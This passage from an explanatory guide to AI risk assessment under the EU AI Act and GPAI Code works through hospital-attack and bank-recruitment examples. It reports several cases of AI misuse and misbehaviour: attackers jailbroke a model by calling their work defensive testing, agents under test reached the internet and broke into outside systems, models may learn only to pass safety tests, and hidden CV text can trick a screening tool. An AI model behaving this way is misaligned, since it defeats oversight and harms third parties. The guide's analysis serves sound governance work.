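The company has to report the difference between the last two rows, because Measure 7.3 requires it to compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. If the safeguards worked half as well as the company believed, the extra damage would be far above €25 million.

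The extra damage depends on how many criminal groups use the model. If that number doubled from 40 to 80, the extra damage with safeguards would double to €50 million a year. Every test score would stay the same, so an assessment that reported only test scores would not show the increase.

The Code allows purely qualitative estimates, which may be the best available for some risks. But one company may rate a risk "moderate" when another would rate the same risk "high". Even rough numbers let an outside reader see which assumption the result depends on, here the 7.5% success rate.

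### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the decision

For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must estimate in its Framework when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Tiers are required for the four named risks, but the company may use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

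Suppose Tier 2 for cyber offence begins when a model completes half of the practice intrusions. The model completed 46%, so it is just below the threshold. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for testing errors, later improvements in the model and safeguard failures. If the company's earlier tests understated a model's ability by up to eight percentage points, the company should plan for 54% and treat the current model as Tier 2. The company would then need to apply the safeguards its Framework prescribes for that tier.

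Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing the model, use it internally or release it only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so in the hospital case the company has to decide whether one extra successful attack a year is tolerable and explain its decision.

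### The judgment on overall systemic risk

Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to judge whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and to describe and justify how they decide. The Code does not define the overall risk or provide a formula for it. Signatories apply their criteria to each identified risk and must then work out for themselves how to reach a conclusion about the total.

Risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. Suppose a provider accepts the risks of cyberattacks and of biological weapons because the same filter blocks dangerous requests of both types. Anyone who gets around the filter removes the protection against both. The provider may note this possibility in each assessment and judge it unlikely, but its overall judgment has to consider both dangers arising at the same time. It can at least list the safeguards and assumptions that several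 of its risk judgments share.

The overall judgment covers every version of the model that contributes to the risk, including widely used versions and those with few safeguards, but not other companies' models. If three providers each accepted one extra hospital attack a year, all three could pass their own tests while hospitals faced three extra attacks a year.

### What the Model Report must contain

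The provider writes up its assessment in a Model Report, which it must normally send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies the main justification without delay.

Several items in the report concern use:

- how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it
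- "uncertainties and assumptions" about its use and its integration into AI systems
- the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold

For the hospital scenario, the second item should include the assumption that 40 groups will use the model. The third might state that the case fails if that number doubles. The Code also gives a material change in the model's use or integrations as an example of a reason to update the report. An auditor can therefore compare the assumptions with what the company later learned about its customers, and ask why it did or did not repeat the assessment.

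The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see for itself how the model behaves. The bank will probably see much less, because the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the provider may remove sensitive material from it.

### What a provider can see after release

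After release, the company has to monitor the model, including in any products it runs itself. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built an early tool for such analysis, called Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024). A language model first records the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups conversations with similar records, and a model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio drops groups that come from too few people and arranges the rest in a hierarchy. Analysts can then see groups such as "web development" or "help with essays", and the size of each, without reading the conversations. On artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics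 with 94% accuracy.

Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Only the pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, so someone reviewing the conversations one at a time would have passed them all.

Later studies give a broader but uneven picture of use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) automatically classified messages from consumer accounts and found that the share unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report found that 77% of use by its API customers was automated, meaning the model completed a task with little human involvement, compared with about half of use on its own chat product. A provider that estimated the risks of the bank's credit assistant from chat data would probably overestimate how closely people check the output.

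Providers also publish reports on misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Anthropic's model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because the tasks ran through accounts on its service. The case supports the Code's requirement for monitoring after release, since checking each request in isolation had let much of the work through.

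### What stays out of view

A provider loses most of this information when it lets people download the model. Copies then run on other companies' computers, where the provider cannot see the conversations. It can still look for traces in public forums, software repositories and known malware, as the Code also suggests, but it cannot count users reliably or switch off a copy. If the hospital attackers used a downloaded model, the provider might learn of it only from the police or the press.

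A provider sees only part of each use, even when the model runs on its own servers. Some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from keeping their data. Others send fragments that mean little without the rest of the system. The bank's credit assistant might send a borrower's records and receive a draft recommendation, but the provider would not see whether the loan officer followed it, whether the borrower was creditworthy, or how a refusal affected the family. It also could not see that an employer whose screening tool runs on a competitor's model had rejected the same borrower.

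The Code reflects these limits by requiring signatories to document how the model is integrated into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This is reasonable, since a company cannot document what it does not know, but it means a provider can submit a complete and honest Model Report that omits most of the settings in which harm occurs.

### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 fills part of the gap by requiring signatories to report serious incidents. They must report an incident if their model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did. The deadlines for the first report run from the day they become aware of the model's involvement.

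| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company would have to report an intrusion into the hospitals' software within five days, or within two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' operation. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. It must analyse the root cause and include any patterns from monitoring, such as near misses, that could reasonably be connected to the incident.

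The last category could include discrimination by a recruitment tool. The model provider would first have to learn about it, and the employer or recruitment-software firm would hold the evidence. Signatories must therefore tell downstream providers and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents. The AI Office has opened its own channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These channels work best for sudden events with an obvious victim. A bank whose tool slightly lowers some borrowers' rankings may never regard that as an incident.

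### How three providers' frameworks compare

Leading AI companies had frameworks for severe risks before the Code existed, and the frameworks' categories only partly match the Code's four named risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research by AI, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

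The main addition to the four risks is AI that speeds up AI research. The Code mentions this as a possible source of loss of control, while the three companies treat it as a separate category. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework left persuasion to be handled outside it, and Anthropic's report has no category for manipulation. Signatories must still assess manipulation, so these public documents cannot be their whole assessment under the Code.

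None of the three has a separate category for discrimination or false statements in ordinary use. This fits Hacker and colleagues' prediction that providers would concentrate on the named risks, but it is weak evidence because a provider may have examined discrimination in its open search and explained the result only in a confidential Model Report.

The companies also reach their conclusions differently:

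| Provider | How it reaches a judgment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | An internal advisory group reviews capabilities and safeguards in each category; company leaders decide |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff argue in writing that safeguards are sufficient for each critical capability level reached; a governance body reviews the case |
| Anthropic (August 2026) | A chain of claims leads to a risk rating for a threat model, meaning one route to catastrophe |

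Under OpenAI's first framework, a model's overall risk score was its highest score in any category, so GPT-4o was rated "medium" in 2024 solely because of its persuasion score. This rule was easy to audit, but it gave a model with one medium risk the same score as a model with four medium risks. OpenAI dropped the overall score in the 2025 version of the framework.

Anthropic's risk ratings can change without a change in the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, reports that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The Code's safety margin is meant for this type of error, in which a provider relies on a safeguard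 that is not fully working.

### METR's test of one such judgment

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. That section rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough threats. One sub-claim is that catastrophe from customers' use of the models is unlikely compared with catastrophe from use inside the company.

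Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence had suggested.

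The Code requires a detailed justification as well as a conclusion, so a correct risk rating is not enough without a sufficient argument. The reason for a rating also affects how long it lasts. If the risk is low because a model cannot do much harm, the rating may expire with the next, more capable model, whereas some of the evidence may carry over if the risk is low because tested safeguards work.

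Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the August report. That second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two assessors can therefore agree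 on the level of risk but disagree on whether a threshold has been passed, which matters under the Code because the tier determines which safeguards the provider needs.

Better access will not settle every such dispute. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but their training may have taught the model only to do well on those tests. An auditor can check that a provider followed its Framework and still be unable to confirm that the resulting estimate is right.

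### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

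Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to model providers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how providers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. This monitoring is the part of the procedure most closely connected with individual uses. Not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A provider that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

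In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during the summer in which AI agents being tested reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

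Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research activities. Samwald and colleagues, however, state that assessment should continue throughout a model's life, including development before release. That supports a broad reading of a signatory's commitments under the code, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the AI Office may have little power at a stage when a model can already do damage.

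No formal investigation of either company had been announced by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings to open in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations have urged EU leaders to go further. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and evaluation results.

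## Assessing a single use case

The bank, unlike the model company, can find out what happens to its own job applicants. Suppose it plans to start using its screening tool in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin to apply. It receives 8,000 applications a year. The tool compares each CV and cover letter with the job description, scores the applicant and writes a short summary. Recruiters read the 2,000 highest-scoring applications, and the bank sends the other 6,000 applicants a standard rejection. About 2,000 of the 8,000 CVs suggest a foreign background, for instance through a name, a first language or a school. The figures are fictitious, but the procedure would suit most high-risk uses.

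### Purpose, people and role

The assessment starts with a description of the use that is precise enough to test. One such description is that the tool ranks outside applicants for branch and office jobs in one country, and that its ranking determines which quarter of the applications a recruiter reads. "Supports recruitment" is too vague, because it could mean anything from correcting spelling to choosing whom to hire.

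The bank then compares this description with the recruitment-software firm's instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow. If the instructions require recruiters to read every application, the bank's plan breaches them.

The bank rejects 6,000 of the applications without anyone reading them. These rejections may also be decisions based solely on automated processing, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that even calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

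Next, the bank lists the people affected. "Applicants" is too broad, because the tool may treat some of them worse than others. The list should include older applicants and people with career breaks, disabilities or foreign qualifications.

The bank is the tool's deployer, but under Article 25(1) it would become the provider if it put its own name on the tool or modified it substantially. It would also become the provider of another system if it changed that system's purpose so that it became high-risk, which can happen by accident. For example, if recruiters began pasting CVs into the bank's general office assistant and asking for a ranking, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system.

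The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies what the original provider must give a firm in that position, including technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The bank should look for such a clause in the office assistant's terms.

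### Classifying the tool

The bank first checks the tool against the practices that Article 5 bans. The tool analyses only text and does not infer emotions, so it passes. A later version that scored video interviews would need a new check.

The tool is on the high-risk list, because point 4 of Annex III covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it does one of the following:

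- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result properly
- prepares material for a human assessment

The recruitment-software firm's tool profiles people, and a listed system that does so is always high-risk. This holds even if the ranking only prepares the recruiter's assessment, as the firm might argue.

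The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help with less obvious cases. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they give examples for each Annex III purpose of systems that are high-risk, that are not, and that qualify for the exemption. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes it. The bank's tool clearly influences the decision, since nobody reads the applications of those in the lower three quarters.

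Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that the exemption is unavailable for complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. This seems to rule out the exemption for a product that splits ranking into several steps, each of which looks procedural. The guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow them.

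The provider decides whether to claim the exemption. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and the authorities can ask to see them. A deployer that buys a recruitment tool sold as exempt should ask for the same document, because the seller benefits from the exemption. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the term "risk hacking" for the danger that firms choose the reading of risk that gives their system a lower classification.

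Finally, the bank considers the transparency duties of Article 50. The tool does not converse with applicants, so the duty to tell them they are dealing with a machine does not apply. The recruitment-software firm may have to mark the summaries as machine-generated.

### The legal duties of the firm and the bank

The high-risk rules divide the work between the recruitment-software firm and the bank.

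| Stage | Recruitment-software firm (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Identify and evaluate risks, test the tool against metrics set in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level (Article 9) | Appoint people with the competence and authority to oversee the tool; tell applicants that it helps to assess them (Article 26) |
| During use | Update the risk assessment with data from customers | Monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and check that any input data under the bank's control is relevant and representative (Article 26) |
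| When something goes wrong | Report serious incidents to the authority (Article 73) | Inform the firm and the authority, and suspend use if the tool presents a risk (Article 26) |

Article 9 also sets an order for the provider's measures. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, rather than only warn about them in the manual. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

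European standards bodies are writing a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, that would give providers a more detailed procedure. It covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* reported in February 2026 that a draft had gone to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry.

### What a downstream firm can learn about the model

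The recruitment-software firm needs information about the model inside its tool. Article 53 requires the model company to give firms that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is classified as having systemic risk.

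Annex XII does not list test results. The recruitment-software firm may know how much text the model can read but not whether it ranks people with career breaks lower. Usually, the firm also cannot test new versions in advance, does not receive reports of failures at other customers, and does not know how many other recruitment tools use the model.

A contract can fill some of these gaps. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to specify the necessary information, technical access and assistance in a written agreement. The European Parliament and Council have made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But a small software firm has little bargaining power against a large model company, and the Act leaves the two to negotiate what is "necessary".

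The bank has no such claim on the model company for its screening tool, because it did not build the tool. It relies on the instructions for use, which must include the tool's accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The bank built the credit assistant itself, so it can ask the model company directly about that system.

### Estimating how often harm occurs

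Gasiola and colleagues point out that no official document, from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines, gives a specific method for calculating risk from probability and severity. The bank therefore has to choose a method and explain its choice.

It begins with discrimination. The bank writes 1,000 pairs of CVs with equal qualifications. In each pair, one CV contains signs of a foreign background and the other does not. In 50 pairs only the CV without these signs reaches the top quarter, and in 20 pairs only the CV with them does. In the remaining pairs, both CVs pass or both fail. The net disadvantage is:

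(50 − 20) / 1,000 = 3.0%

Among the 2,000 applicants with such CVs, about 60 a year would lose a recruiter's attention because of their background. Chance may have affected the result, so the bank also calculates an approximate 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(50 + 20) / 1,000 = 1.6 percentage points

The true disadvantage is therefore probably between 1.4% and 4.6%, or 28 to 92 people a year.

The bank must choose which event's probability to report. The chance of harm is 3.0% for an applicant with a foreign background and 0.75% for an average applicant. The chance that the tool harms at least one person during the year is almost 100%. All three figures describe the same tool, so a firm that wants a low score could report only the second. Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under several definitions. The bank uses the chance for an exposed person and always reports the expected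 number of people harmed alongside it.

Testing too little can also produce a low score. The bank checks 3,000 summaries for health details that the tool should have left out and finds none. It can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 8 people a year. If it had checked only 30 summaries and found none, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 9.5%, or 760 people. A firm that could treat both results as zero risk would have a reason to keep its tests small.

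### Scoring likelihood and severity

The bank uses four levels of likelihood, based on the share of exposed people who are harmed in a year: below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 5%, and above 5%. It also defines four levels of severity:

1. **Minor:** a brief inconvenience.
2. **Moderate:** the loss of an opportunity that the person can replace.
3. **Serious:** a violation of a fundamental right or a lasting loss.
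4. **Grave:** irreversible damage to life, health or livelihood.

| Harm | People exposed | Share harmed | People a year | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking because of a foreign background | 2,000 | 3.0% | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| A misread CV puts a suitable applicant below the cut-off | 8,000 | 1.5% | 120 | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden text in one CV tricks the tool and displaces another applicant | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 2 | 2 |
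| Health details from a cover letter reach the hiring manager | 8,000 | Below 0.1% | Up to 8 | 1 | 3 |

Many firms multiply the two levels, which here gives scores of 9, 6, 4 and 3 and puts the health details last. But the levels are ranks, and level 3 need not be one and a half times as bad as level 2, so the order in which the bank tackles its problems can depend on the scale it chooses. If it multiplied severity by the number of people, misread CVs would score 240 and discrimination 180. If it first replaced the four severity levels with weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, discrimination would score 540 and misread CVs 360.

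Money would provide a common unit, but it is a poor measure of harm to some rights. Courts do sometimes award money for such harm, and Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which EU judges awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. A similar sum for a lost interview would reflect little of the wrong that discrimination does to a person.

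Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor ranks harms by severity before considering probability. They note that the Act bans some practices however unlikely the harm, and that Annex III consists of uses with severe effects. Multiplying probability by severity can make a rare but extreme harm look negligible. Under the severity-first approach, the bank would examine discrimination and the disclosure of health details first.

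This order seems better for rights, but it can neglect smaller harms that occur often. The tool misreads the CVs of 120 suitable applicants a year, twice as many people as it disadvantages because of a foreign background. Gasiola and colleagues themselves warn that low-severity harms can add up to a high risk. The bank should therefore set a second threshold, for example by fully examining any harm that affects more than 100 people a year.

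Another method, written for EU-funded research projects, rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averages across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Averaging would let good protection of applicants' privacy offset discrimination against them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, though the document is expressly not official EU guidance. The Catalan data protection authority has released a free desktop tool that also rates each affected right on four levels (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

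### Controls and residual risk

The recruitment-software firm changes the tool to remove names, addresses and photographs before the model reads an application. The languages and schools listed still hint at a person's background. In a new test with 1,000 pairs, the model favours the CV without signs of a foreign background in 28 pairs and the other CV in 22, so the net disadvantage falls to 0.6%.

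That would put the likelihood at level 2, but the margin of error is 1.4 points, so the true figure could be as high as 2.0%, which is level 3. The bank can easily generate more CVs, so it repeats the test with 12,000 pairs. This time the CV without foreign signs does better in 330 pairs and the other CV in 270. The net disadvantage is 0.5%, with a margin of 0.4 points, so even the upper limit of 0.9% is within level 2.

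| Harm | Control | Likelihood before and after | People a year before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign background | Remove identifying details | 3 → 2 | 60 → 10 |
| Misread CV | Correct the reading of foreign qualifications and unusual layouts | 3 → 2 | 120 → 56 |
| Hidden text | Delete invisible text before ranking | 2 → 1 | 40 → 4 |
| Health details | Block health terms in summaries | 1 → 1 | Up to 8 → up to 8 |

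There is no improvement in the last row because the bank has not yet run a test large enough to show a lower rate. Severity stays the same in every row because the controls make the harms rarer but not milder.

The bank also has recruiters read a random tenth of the 6,000 low-ranked applications. On average, they would find only one of the ten people still disadvantaged by their background, so the review barely reduces the harm. It is still useful because it can reveal errors that the artificial CVs do not contain.

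To check real outcomes by ethnic origin, the bank would need sensitive personal data. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, allows deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they cannot do this with other data, including synthetic data. The bank would have to explain why its invented CVs are not enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

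A likelihood of level 2 does not by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable, but it sets no numerical threshold. Equality law has no general exception for practices that harm only a few people. If the tool's use of language or schooling puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a disadvantage, the bank must be able to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is necessary for the job. A language criterion may well meet this test for a post that requires fluent German, but a preference for certain secondary schools probably does not.

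The bank should also compare the tool with its current process. If recruiters working alone disadvantaged 40 people a year because of their background, compared with ten for the tool, the bank would have a good reason to prefer the tool. That improvement would not be a defence against a claim by one of the ten.

### Sign-off, review and incidents

The head of recruitment, who wants the tool, should not be the only person to approve it. At the bank, the head of recruitment is responsible for the assessment, the data protection officer and the compliance department challenge it, and an executive outside recruitment signs it. The record lists the versions of the tool and the model, the test results, the residual risks and the reasons for accepting them.

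The approval lasts twelve months. An earlier review follows if:

- the recruitment-software firm or the model company announces a new version of the model
- the upper limit of the disadvantage in a monthly repeat of the 12,000-pair test exceeds 1%
- applications rise above 12,000 a year
- recruiters want to use the tool for promotions or in another country
- the bank upholds a complaint about a ranking

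Numerical triggers matter because rankings can change gradually. Without them, staff may never feel obliged to act if the gap grows only slightly each month.

The bank and the recruitment-software firm must also report some failures to the authorities. A serious incident under the Act includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it covers unlawful discrimination by the screening tool. The bank must immediately inform the firm and then the authority. Under Article 73, the firm must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the tool and the breach, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it or the bank becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

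It is less clear when a statistical pattern becomes an incident. A monthly test that shows a 3% disadvantage suggests that there are dozens of victims, without identifying any of them. The bank should decide before launch which result it will treat as a suspected breach, because once the tool is in use it will have an interest in setting a high threshold.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

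*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services must assess every high-risk system on the Annex III list except those for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must assess only systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance (points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III). The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

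The bank must therefore carry out the assessment for its credit assistant but, as an ordinary private company, probably not for its screening tool. A savings bank established under public law, as many are in Germany, would probably need one for both. This distinction has little to do with harm, since losing a job opportunity can be as serious as being refused a loan, so a private employer has good reason to use the same format voluntarily.

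The assessment has six parts:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the categories of people likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. the arrangements for human oversight
6. the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

Most of the content is already in the bank's file on the screening tool. Article 27 does not require scores, so a deployer could describe the risk of discrimination without estimating how many people it affects. An assessment with numerical estimates is more useful because a later reader can check whether the estimates were right.

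The draft template, published on 16 November 2026, follows these six parts, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and an explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment and when. The consultation is open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the template on one of their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

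To save work, deployers may refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing of personal data. In similar cases, they may also rely on their own earlier assessment or an existing one by the provider, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* sets out. A provider's assessment will rarely cover how a particular bank uses the ranking, so a bank that only copied it would miss the 6,000 unread applications. The deployer must update its assessment when any of the six parts is out of date.

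National governments may be able to demand more from public bodies than the Act requires. The journal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, whereas providers have the same duties throughout the EU.

Many firms will need the template. FRA's *Assessing high risk AI* (2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The finding comes from interviews with providers, deployers and experts, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it suggests that staff who do not know which rights a hiring tool can affect will need more than a form with six headings.

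### Voluntary methods

Firms also use general methods for managing AI risk. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It has four functions: Govern (assign responsibility and set policies), Map (describe the use and its context), Measure (test and estimate) and Manage (choose controls and follow up). The bank's purpose statement is part of Map, and its pairs of CVs are part of Measure. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

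The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and audits through which a firm manages all its AI. An outside auditor can certify that the bank has such a system and follows it. The certificate does not mean that the screening tool is fair, and it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42005 is more relevant here because it gives guidance on assessing how one AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, though it does not lead to certification.

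The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (February 2026) starts with harm to people and the environment and traces it through a firm's suppliers and customers. Its suggestions include setting thresholds for low, medium and high risk, keeping an up-to-date register of AI systems, and completing a short questionnaire for every new system, with a deeper assessment if the answers suggest high risk. It also warns that two systems that are harmless separately can cause harm if they interact without safeguards. Voluntary methods rarely consider risks beyond the single system.

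| Method | Main object | What the bank gains | What it must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The risk process | A common structure for different departments | How much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Roles and records that an auditor can certify | Whether a particular tool is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One system's effects | A guide to documenting who is affected and how | How to weigh different effects |
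| OECD guidance | Harm across business relationships | Questions for suppliers, and attention to affected people and remedies | Which harms to look for |

The OECD shows where the methods overlap but states that its comparison is not an equivalency framework. A bank with an ISO certificate may still fall short of the OECD's due diligence, which includes involving affected people and helping to remedy harm.

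OECD Watch, a civil-society network that campaigned for stronger text, criticises the OECD guidance for not listing the wide range of harms with detailed examples. It also objects that the guidance does not cover repressive governments as users of AI, and only implies that other standards are weak on remedies and on involving affected people. It values the six-step approach and the emphasis on engagement, though. The first criticism matters most for the bank, because the OECD lists high-risk uses, but a recruitment manager who already knows that hiring is sensitive needs to know what can go wrong.

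### Deciding how much scrutiny a use needs

A full assessment takes weeks and a large firm may have hundreds of AI uses, so most large firms sort them first. The consulting firm EY has three tracks, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Ideas with a clear business case that meet the firm's security, ethics and compliance rules take a fast track, followed by a quarterly review. Riskier uses go to a second tier or a high-governance process, often with closer monitoring and more safeguards.

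At the bank, a tool that drafts job advertisements might take the fast track, while the screening tool would need the strictest one. EY's quarterly review is sensible because a use can become riskier after approval. But expected profit is a poor criterion for light scrutiny. Even the screening tool has an excellent business case, because it spares recruiters from reading 6,000 applications.

An EY survey of nearly 1,000 executives found that companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks. This does not prove that the principles caused the difference, since better-managed companies may be more likely both to adopt principles and to avoid trouble. EY also has an interest in the finding because it sells advice on responsible AI.

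### Questions that single-use forms leave out

**What else runs on this model?** The form for the screening tool may include the name of the underlying model, but it seldom lists the other tools that depend on it. The bank could find these tools in minutes if its AI register, the list of its AI uses, had a column for the model and its version. The credit assistant and the chatbot would then appear beside the screening tool, and the bank would review all three when a new model version was announced.

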